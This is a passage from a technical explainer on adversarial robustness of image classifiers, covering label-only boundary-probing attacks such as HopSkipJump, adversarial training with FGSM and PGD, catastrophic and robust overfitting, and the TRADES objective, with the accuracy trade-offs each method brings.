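# Training classifiers to resist adversarial probing, and what it costs in accuracy

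## Decision boundaries and the attacks that probe them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "ship" for a photograph. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on deliberately altered ones. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that for virtually any image a network classifies correctly, a barely perceptible alteration can change the network's answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust to the extent that it has few of them.

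An attacker who can submit inputs and see the classifier's answers can probe it without knowing how it works. They change an input slightly, check whether the answer changes, and try again. Each answer reveals a little more about the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another. Developers try to make this harder by changing the network's training objective, but this often reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. Evaluating any such method therefore requires measuring both the resistance it adds and the accuracy it loses.

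### Scores, labels and thresholds

A neural network does not produce a label directly. It takes the input as a long list of numbers, x, and computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. A formula named softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

Suppose the logits for an image are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "ship". The probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, "cat".

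If someone gradually alters the image to raise the "dog" score, the answer stays "cat" until the two scores are equal, then becomes "dog". The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which such a switch happens. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with one label, and the boundary is the surface between them.

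Detectors that answer yes or no usually compute a single score and compare it to a decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the system blocks inputs that score above 0.8 and passes those that score below it. The detector's boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly 0.8. The operator can change the threshold without modifying the network.

### How large a change, and how to count the failures

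An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace a cat with a ship, and the classifier is then correct to label the image "ship". Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Two ways of measuring that change are common.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker make large changes to a few numbers or tiny changes to all of them. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers moves each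 by a little over 2 steps. Changing every number by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, so the same ε allows very different amounts of change under the two norms.

Four measures recur in the literature, and one hypothetical example can illustrate them all. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 images, 500 forbidden and 500 harmless. It blocks 440 of the forbidden images and passes 460 of the harmless ones.

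- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the detector gets right: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags: 40 of 500, or 8%.
- An attacker then works on the 900 correctly classified images within a stated budget and flips the answer on 540. The attack success rate is 540 of 900, or 60%.
- Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the detector still gets right under that attack: 360 of 1,000, or 36%.

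*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gives accuracy under attack as the original accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate, so here it is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack and a particular budget. Finding the worst possible change to an image is generally intractable, so attacks only approximate it, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only inputs for which a proof shows that no change within the budget causes a misclassification. Another measure, the average distance from the test inputs to the boundary, needs no budget. Attack papers often report something close to it, the median size of the smallest successful change found for each input. A better attack might have found a smaller change, so these figures tend to overstate the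 distance.

### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of finding an adversarial example depends on what the attacker can see, and attacks are usually divided into three levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change the input to raise a score fastest. In a score-based attack, the attacker can't see the network itself but can see its output probabilities. The attacker can then estimate the gradient numerically by making small changes to an input and observing how the probabilities change, such as "cat" falling from 0.71 to 0.70. At the third level, the attacker sees only the final label. These attacks are called label-only, hard-label, decision-based or boundary-probing.

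*GuidedRay* (2026), a recent label-only attack, works under a typically strict version of the third level, in which the attacker has a fixed number of queries and no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, logits, confidence scores or training data. Access at the middle level also varies. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks that don't use the model's internals, and separated services that return every score from those that return only the top few. They also observed that rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion can limit the number of queries in practice, which is why researchers count queries so carefully.

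Existing attacks do not always benefit from more information, although in principle an attacker who has more can do at least as well by ignoring the extra. When Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to the case where only the top score is visible, a label-only attack mostly beat it.

Of the three levels, label-only access seems the hardest for an attacker to exploit. A small change to an image well inside its region does not alter the label, so almost every query returns the same answer, and the attacker cannot tell whether the change moved the image closer to the boundary. Attackers therefore work at the boundary, because only there can a small change alter the label and give them useful information.

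### Finding the way by labels alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack that worked on large image classifiers. Earlier methods had mostly started with the original image and altered it until the label changed. The Boundary Attack instead starts with an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, such as random noise, and gradually moves it closer to the original while keeping it on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

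Each round has two moves. The attack first takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it then takes a short step towards the original. It keeps each move only if the label stays wrong. The attack adjusts its step sizes according to how many sideways steps keep the wrong label. A smooth boundary looks flat close up, so about half of short random sideways steps from a point on it land on each side. If far fewer than half keep the wrong label, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

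The Boundary Attack did nearly as well as white-box attacks, which have full access to the model. On ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), its median squared change per colour value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack, one of the strongest white-box attacks of the time. DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations per image, while the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million predictions to converge fully, although its changes became imperceptible long before that.

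Much of that work is wasted. Each rejected step uses a query and shows that its direction leads back across the boundary, but the attack discards this result. HopSkipJump, an attack by Chen and colleagues, uses the rejections. It repeats three operations.

1. *Bisect.* The attacker has one misclassified image and the correctly classified original. The boundary must cross the line between them, so the attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats. For a CIFAR-10 image at the recommended precision this takes about 18 queries.
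2. *Infer the direction.* From the point just found, the attacker takes a batch of tiny steps in random directions u₁, …, u_B and records φ = +1 for each that stays misclassified and φ = −1 for each that does not. The average of the products φ_b·u_b estimates the direction that leads most directly away from the boundary into the misclassified region.
3. *Step.* The attacker moves in that direction, halving the step if it lands back among the correctly classified images, and then bisects again towards the original.

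The second operation averages random steps, each of which has a part along the boundary and a part across it. The parts along the boundary are equally likely to point either way, so they tend to cancel. The sign φ turns the parts across the boundary to face the same way, so they add up. Chen and colleagues proved that the direction of the expected estimate approaches the right one as the test steps shrink. They also proved that, for two classes, a smooth score and exact gradients, the repeated steps settle at a point where the line back to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has that property, but other points can have it too.

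How much is a batch of yes-or-no answers worth? Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give the starting point. If the boundary is not too curved, a walk in a random direction has to go about √d times as far to reach it as a walk in the best direction, where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is a factor of about 55, which explains why networks shrug off random noise and yet give way to a chosen change of the same size. A formula in Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, supplies the other half, for an estimate very like HopSkipJump's. With q answers, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction averages

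(1/d) × (1 + (2/π)(q − 1))

For q = 100 and d = 3,072 this is about 0.021, compared with 0.0003 for a blind guess. The estimate is still poor, with an angle of more than 80 degrees, but a hundred one-bit answers have reduced the factor of 55 to about 7, and the attacker can send many such batches of queries.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on undefended networks, using 1,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The entries are median ℓ2 distances between each original image and its misclassified version, with any wrong label counted as a success.

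| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

A distance of 0.56 on CIFAR-10, if spread evenly, changes each colour value by less than 3 steps out of 255, and a distance of 0.13 changes it by less than one. A version of the attack tuned to the ℓ∞ norm brought roughly 70% of the images within the budget of 8/255 using 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to do as well.

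Forcing one particular wrong label is harder. On CIFAR-10 the median distance for these targeted attacks was 2.53 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000, and on ImageNet it was still 10.95 after 20,000. Even so, targeted HopSkipJump matched Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On small images, hiding the weights of an undefended network does little more than slow an attacker down.

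These results are from 2019, and later methods are much faster. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested attacks on Inception-v4, an undefended ImageNet network. HopSkipJump reached a mean ℓ2 distance of 11.65 after 10,000 queries. Their best method reached 3.05 using two surrogate models, which are networks that the attacker owns and can inspect for hints about promising directions. Without surrogates, they reached 3.92 by limiting the search to a smaller set of coarser changes.

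### Close, and smoother than it looks

The decision boundary of an ordinary network comes too close to the data. Recent measurements do not support the idea that the boundary is jagged, with occasional spikes reaching towards the data for a prober to find.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and, with full access to a ResNet-50, searched for the shortest path from each image to the decision boundary. They then repeated the search at right angles to all the directions already found, until they had 50. The network's clean accuracy was 95.25%. An ℓ2 change of 0.1 along the first direction cut it to 51.43%, and a change of 0.25, little more than one step in 255 per colour value, cut it to 1.91%. Even along the tenth direction, a change of 0.25 left an accuracy of only 10.48%. The distance to the boundary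 grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and mostly stayed small between these directions. Paiton and colleagues reject sharp protrusions of the boundary as the explanation of adversarial examples, since isolated spikes should have left the later directions far safer. The sample was small, but the pattern also held on a larger network.

A truly jagged boundary would also be hard to probe. HopSkipJump estimates a direction from a small patch of the boundary and then takes a much longer step in that direction. The error bound of Chen and colleagues grows with how quickly the gradient changes direction from place to place, so on a very ragged surface the estimate would become inaccurate almost immediately. An orderly surface helps the attacker. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, found that the boundary near the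 data is flat in most directions and curved in a few, and that the classifier is most vulnerable in the curved ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues add that how easily an image can be altered to fool the classifier depends on its distance from the boundary rather than on the boundary's shape as such, although curvature and vulnerability tend to occur together in neural networks. If the word "jagged" is used, it should mean that the boundary bends in close to the data along many directions at once, and does so smoothly enough for an attacker to follow.

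### Moving the threshold and reshaping the boundary

The operator of a detector has a cheap response to an attacker who gets forbidden inputs through, which is to lower the threshold. A rough formula shows what this achieves. Near a given input the score changes at some rate per unit of ℓ2 distance, its slope, and over short distances

distance to the boundary ≈ (score − threshold) / slope

Suppose a classifier blocks images that score above 0.80, and the score has a slope of 1. A forbidden image that scores 0.90 can get through with a change of size 0.10. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raises the required change to 0.20, but it also blocks every harmless image that scores between 0.70 and 0.80, and a harmless image at 0.65 is now 0.05 from the boundary instead of 0.15. The classifier misses fewer forbidden images but produces more false positives. The score function is unchanged and just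 as steep, and a prober can follow the new boundary as easily as the old one. A classifier that picks the highest score among many classes has no single threshold to move.

Retraining can change the other part of the formula, the slope of the score. If the network learns a score with half the slope and still gives the forbidden image 0.90, the image's distance from the boundary doubles with the threshold left at 0.80. Harmless images on the other side also move further from the boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat this greater distance between the boundary and the data as the mark of true robustness. A defence that only makes the gradients useless to an attacker leaves the boundary where it was, so it doesn't stop an attacker who uses only the classifier's labels.

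A gentler score may fail to separate nearby inputs from different classes, causing the network to make new mistakes on clean inputs. Paiton and colleagues also measured a second ResNet-50 of the same design, which its developers had adversarially trained, meaning they trained it on inputs altered by an attack on the network itself. At an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 along the most dangerous direction, its accuracy was 65.4%, compared with zero for the ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean inputs was 90.83%, about four and a half points lower than the ordinary network's.

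## Training on worst-case inputs

The two ResNet-50 networks that Paiton and colleagues compared were trained differently. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. For each small batch of images, the training program computes the average loss and its gradient with respect to the weights, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program never checks how the network classifies images close to those in the batch.

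In adversarial training, an attack alters the images in each batch before the update to raise the current network's loss, while staying within the perturbation budget. The update then lowers the loss on the altered images.

### One gradient step

The idea became practical when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a cheap way to produce the altered images. Earlier work had solved a slow optimisation problem for every image. They used a single formula:

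x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each colour value in the image, and its sign shows whether raising that value would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, and an adversarially trained one 17.9%. Error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, though MNIST is an easy task. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified between 86% and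 90% of the attacked digits, because random changes seldom reach the decision boundary and so rarely produce hard cases to train on.

### A worked example with two inputs

For a linear score, the FGSM step is the exact worst case, so a linear classifier is a simple way to show which weights give a low worst-case loss. Suppose the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the classifier answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. On an input with label +1, its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−score)). Take the input x = (2, 0.2) with label +1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, meaning each number can change by up to 0.3.

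With weights (1, 5), the score is 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3.0. Both weights are positive, so the attacker lowers both inputs by 0.3, to (1.7, −0.1), and the score drops to 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. With weights (1, 0), the score starts lower, at 2.0, but the attacker can only reduce it to 1.7.

| Weights | Clean score | Worst-case score | Clean loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.049 | 0.263 |
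| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.127 | 0.168 |

Ordinary training prefers (1, 5) and adversarial training prefers (1, 0).

The general rule takes a few lines. A change δ to the input adds w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … to the score. If the label is +1, the attacker wants this sum to be as negative as possible, and can choose each δᵢ separately: −ε where the weight is positive and +ε where it is negative. Either way the contribution is −ε|wᵢ|. If the label is −1, the attacker reverses every sign and raises the score by the same amount. The worst-case score is therefore worse than the clean one by exactly

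ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, is the ℓ1 norm. In the example this is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for the first classifier and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the second. Dividing the score by the same norm gives the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary, which is 3.0/6 = 0.5 for the first and 2.0/1 = 2.0 for the second. The classifier with the higher score is four times closer to the boundary, because its score is so much steeper.

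The sum has one term per input, so it grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that changing each of n inputs by ε can lower the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. On a CIFAR-10 image, thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score.

The example also shows why training on worst-case inputs can lower accuracy when there is no attack. Another input with label +1 is at (−0.1, 0.2). Weights (1, 5) give it a score of 0.9, which is correct, and weights (1, 0) give it a score of −0.1, which is wrong. The second input number helps predict the label, but its value is smaller than the attacker's budget, so a classifier that relies on it gets this case right only when nobody is attacking. Training with the worst-case loss therefore produces a classifier that ignores the second number.

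Goodfellow and colleagues distinguish adversarial training from weight decay, an older technique that penalizes large weights by adding a term to the loss. In adversarial training, the term ε‖w‖₁ is inside the logarithm, so its influence fades once the classifier gets an example right by a wide margin, while an ordinary ℓ1 penalty continues to apply. On MNIST, even a penalty coefficient of 0.0025 kept their network above 5% error on its training set, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

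### The min–max objective

In a deep network, the FGSM step is exact only if the loss is close to linear across the whole perturbation budget, which it often isn't. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

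Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal without tying it to any particular attack:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the loss on the worst altered version of an image within the budget. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this loss, where E is the average over the data. A small enough inner maximum for a given image would guarantee that no allowed change can fool the network on that image, but in practice training has to rely on an estimate of the maximum.

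Mądry and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes several small FGSM steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

The step size is α, and "clip" sets any value beyond ±ε to the nearer limit. The full training loop runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Give each image a random starting change δ within the budget.
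3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each altered image, update δ by the formula above, and repeat N times with the weights held fixed.
4. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch, so that the next attack targets the new weights.

For CIFAR-10, the attack took N = 7 steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Four steps in one direction are enough to get from the original image to the limit, so the attack has some steps left to change direction.

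The first of the procedure's two assumptions is that PGD comes close to the true inner maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of two data sets and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points per image. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient attacks would not do much better. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there could still be an isolated image with a much higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

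The other assumption, in step 4, is that the update can treat the worst δ as fixed even though it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the maximum is exact. Common network designs are not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, so the theorem only suggests that the method should work. In practice, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

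PGD training also requires a large enough network. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class when trained with PGD.

In the first convincing result, from 2017, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) retested it with a slightly different twenty-step attack and measured 47.04%. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by under half a point, and the network still classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. Larger networks and synthetic training data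 have since raised the CIFAR-10 numbers considerably.

### Sudden collapse in one-step training

Using one attack step per update instead of seven would take much less computation. Mądry and colleagues had already found that FGSM training fails at large budgets, where the network learned to handle the FGSM images but had no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter found in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that the outcome depends on small details of the single step. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times, at a budget of 8/255.

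| One-step training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. It typically happens within a few epochs (passes through the training images), and there is no warning sign in clean accuracy. They also concluded that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their own table is less favourable to the one-step method, since seven-step PGD with the same techniques for speeding up training reached 50.69% accuracy under attack and 82.46% clean accuracy.

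*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what goes wrong geometrically. The researchers attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of different sizes. A step of 6/255 rarely fooled it, but a step of 2/255 often did. The network classified the original image and points near one full step away correctly, but misclassified a pocket between them. Training had bent the decision boundary around the two places it checked instead of pushing it further from the data. PGD finds the pocket because it takes small steps.

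In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) showed that a random start shortens the total change on average, and that the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over a shorter distance. They concluded that this is why a random start helps, and rejected Wong and colleagues' earlier suggestion that it helps by making the training attacks more varied. If they are right, the protection should fail once the budget is large enough, and in their experiments it did.

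One-step training with a random start can also fail later in training. Jia, Zhang and colleagues found in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) that a random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from about the 20th epoch to about the 70th. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Li, Wang and colleagues removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and ended up robust, while the standard one-step method with a random start collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

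Later methods try to make the single step more reliable. Some penalise curvature of the loss near the data, and others adapt the step size. Teymourian and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that sets the step for each image by comparing its random starting noise with the direction of the gradient. Their own method, SORA, sets one step size for the whole network from information that training already produces. One-step training computes the gradient g at the starting image to make the attack, then the gradient g′ at the attacked image while updating the weights. The two gradients are equal if the loss is linear but differ if it curves sharply. In one training run, the agreement between them began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly separated from accuracy under FGSM.

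SORA turns this signal into a step size:

α = min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − r))

where r is a running average of sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁. On a perfectly linear loss r equals 1 and the step takes its maximum, which is 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. With α₀ = 0.02, the value they used throughout, the step starts to shrink when r falls below about 0.68. Each colour value then gets its own random step between zero and α, so the network can't learn to be safe only at one fixed distance.

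The benefit depends heavily on the data. On CIFAR-10 the formula set the step to its maximum for nearly the whole run, so adapting it can have made little difference. PathMNIST, a set of medical images, is harder for one-step methods. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, SORA classified 35.54% of PathMNIST images correctly, with a clean accuracy of 84.88%. Two well-regarded competing methods, N-FGSM and AAER, classified about 1.9% correctly under attack. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet the gap in robust accuracy was much smaller, 18.56% for SORA against 17.18% for AAER, but SORA's clean accuracy was nine points higher. Teymourian and colleagues ran all the methods with fixed settings, which suits SORA because it was designed to need no tuning. They also searched for better settings for the competing methods on PathMNIST, and found none that worked there without a significant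 loss on other data sets such as CIFAR-10.

### Robust accuracy that falls late in training

Training with many attack steps largely avoids the sudden collapse, but robustness can still decline gradually if training continues too long. Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images keeps improving or at least holds steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this pattern doesn't hold for adversarial training. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after epoch 100, when the schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising throughout. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, further training of a publicly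 released robust network reduced robust accuracy on test images from 37.3% to 14.5%.

Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The network resists PGD well on its training images but not on new ones, whereas a network with catastrophic overfitting fails against PGD even on its training images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that a ResNet-18 after 200 epochs had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. In ordinary training, the corresponding gap in clean accuracy stays below ten points.

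The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them as training went on, and kept the weights from the epoch with the best result. For a ResNet-18, this gave a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when the best epoch was chosen using the test images themselves. They also tried penalties on the weights, smoother training schedules, and two ways of varying the training images, but none did better than early stopping alone.

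Their result also showed that much of the apparent advantage of newer objectives up to 2020 had come from choosing a good epoch. TRADES, a rival objective by Zhang and colleagues, had reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for the original PGD network. With the same architecture and the same kind of attack, plain PGD training reached 57.7% when stopped at the right epoch.

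Early stopping leaves something unused, though. At around epoch 100, when it halts, the ResNet-18 in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* classified only about 60% of its attacked training images correctly. The method that the paper proposes lets training run on and tries to prevent the gap from opening. It starts from an observed pattern: the gap is small when the loss is flat around the current weights, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise it, and it grows as the loss becomes sharper. The objective therefore includes a second attack, on the weights themselves:

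minimise over w: max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in every layer l

Here ρ is the average worst-case loss from the min–max objective, w is the weights, v is the change to them, and γ limits the size of v relative to w. For each batch, the program first attacks the images with PGD. It then moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss over the whole batch, computes the training gradient there, applies the update, and subtracts v. One such step per batch is enough, so the method adds little computation.

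The paper reports consistent gains from adding this step to several forms of adversarial training. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) likewise observes that most remedies for robust overfitting lead to flatter solutions. But flatness alone doesn't guarantee the best robust accuracy. In the comparison that motivated weight perturbation, early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because the network hadn't learned enough from the training images.

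Weight averaging also steadies the end of training. The program keeps a running average of the weights over many updates and uses it as the finished network, so no single late update has much influence. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) combines automatic weight averaging with a penalty on how sharply the network's output can change, and applies both to one-step training.

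These remedies reduce the effects of overfitting without explaining what the network overfits to. One recent answer is that some training images are too hard for a given network to learn robustly. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its best epoch. For MobileNet-V2, a small design, 8,979 training images were too hard for all 60 networks. The count was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, the largest design. A network can lower its loss on such images only by memorising accidental details, and according to Lee and Chung, this memorisation later damages its robustness.

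Lee and Chung's supporting experiment uses distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's probabilities instead of the bare labels. The student overfitted less when the teacher was a copy saved at its best epoch, and more when it was a copy saved at the end of training. According to Lee and Chung, a good teacher gives uncertain predictions for the unlearnable images, which don't push the student to memorise them. They also prove that the mechanism operates in a two-layer network, but the proof assumes that the student cannot represent the features of the hard images. The proof therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, while the evidence that it drives overfitting in real networks comes from the experiments.

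### What the extra computation costs

Each attack step needs a gradient computation about as large as the one that updates the weights. With ten attack steps, each batch requires eleven gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues report that the slowdown is typically more than tenfold. One-step training needs two gradient computations per batch, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

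Early adversarial training took so long in large part because training in general was slow. Wong and colleagues cite 80 hours for the original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and 10 hours for a 2019 method that used each gradient both to alter the images and to update the weights. With lower-precision arithmetic, a faster training schedule and a different network, Wong's group completed a seven-step PGD run in 69 minutes and one-step runs in about 12. Multi-step training had become practical for small images, but it still took more than five times as long as one-step training.

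Memory is a separate difficulty with large pretrained networks. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took ViT-B, an 85-million-weight image network pretrained on ImageNet, and made it robust on CIFAR-10. During adversarial training, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Their method spends one epoch finding the weights with the largest gradients under attack and then trains only those, which make up 3.6% of the network.

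This lowered peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB but saved almost no time. A training step took 1.11 seconds, compared with 1.12 for the full network, because the program still has to run the attack and compute every gradient before it discards most of them. The memory saving should matter more for larger networks, since it grows with the number of weights.

Robustness depends heavily on which weights are trained. Wang and colleagues chose them by their gradients under attack and got 44.41% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Choosing them by their gradients on clean images gave 25.36%, and training a random 5% gave 11.92%. Sparse training did not reduce ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack (41.61%, compared with 41.16% for full training), but it lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 82.55%. On a smaller network, ViT-S, it lost about two points of robust accuracy and five points of clean accuracy.

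## Objectives that push the boundary away from the data

PGD training computes its loss only on altered images, so a developer who wants better accuracy on ordinary inputs can adjust little except the perturbation budget. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, has separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness, with a weight that sets the balance between them. Many later objectives change one part of TRADES or plain PGD training, often with the claim that the change can improve both accuracy and robustness.

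### Natural error plus boundary error

A classifier can fail on an input under attack in two ways. It may get the unaltered input wrong, so that the attacker has nothing to do. Or it may get the unaltered input right while the decision boundary passes within ε of it, so that some allowed change flips the answer. No input fails in both ways, so the shares add up:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

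Natural error is one minus clean accuracy. The hypothetical detector classified 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attacker then made it misclassify 540 of those. Its natural error is 10%. If the attacker found every image that could be flipped, its boundary error is 54% and its robust error is 64%.

With two classes, let the label Y be +1 or −1 and let the classifier answer with the sign of its score f(X). Then

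R_rob(f) = P[f(X)Y ≤ 0] + P[f(X)Y > 0, and f(X)f(X′) ≤ 0 for some X′ within ε of X]

Gradient training can't minimise these shares directly. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change any answers, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each share with a smooth upper bound.

A function φ such as the logistic loss, φ(a) = log₂(1 + e^(−a)), is never negative, equals 1 at a = 0, and is larger than 1 when a is negative. If some neighbour X′ lies across the boundary from X, the product f(X)f(X′) is zero or negative, so φ of that product is at least 1. The largest φ over the neighbourhood is therefore at least 1 for every input that counts towards the boundary error. Since it is never negative for the other inputs, its average over all inputs is at least as large as the boundary error. Dividing the product by a positive number λ doesn't change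 its sign, so the argument works for any such λ.

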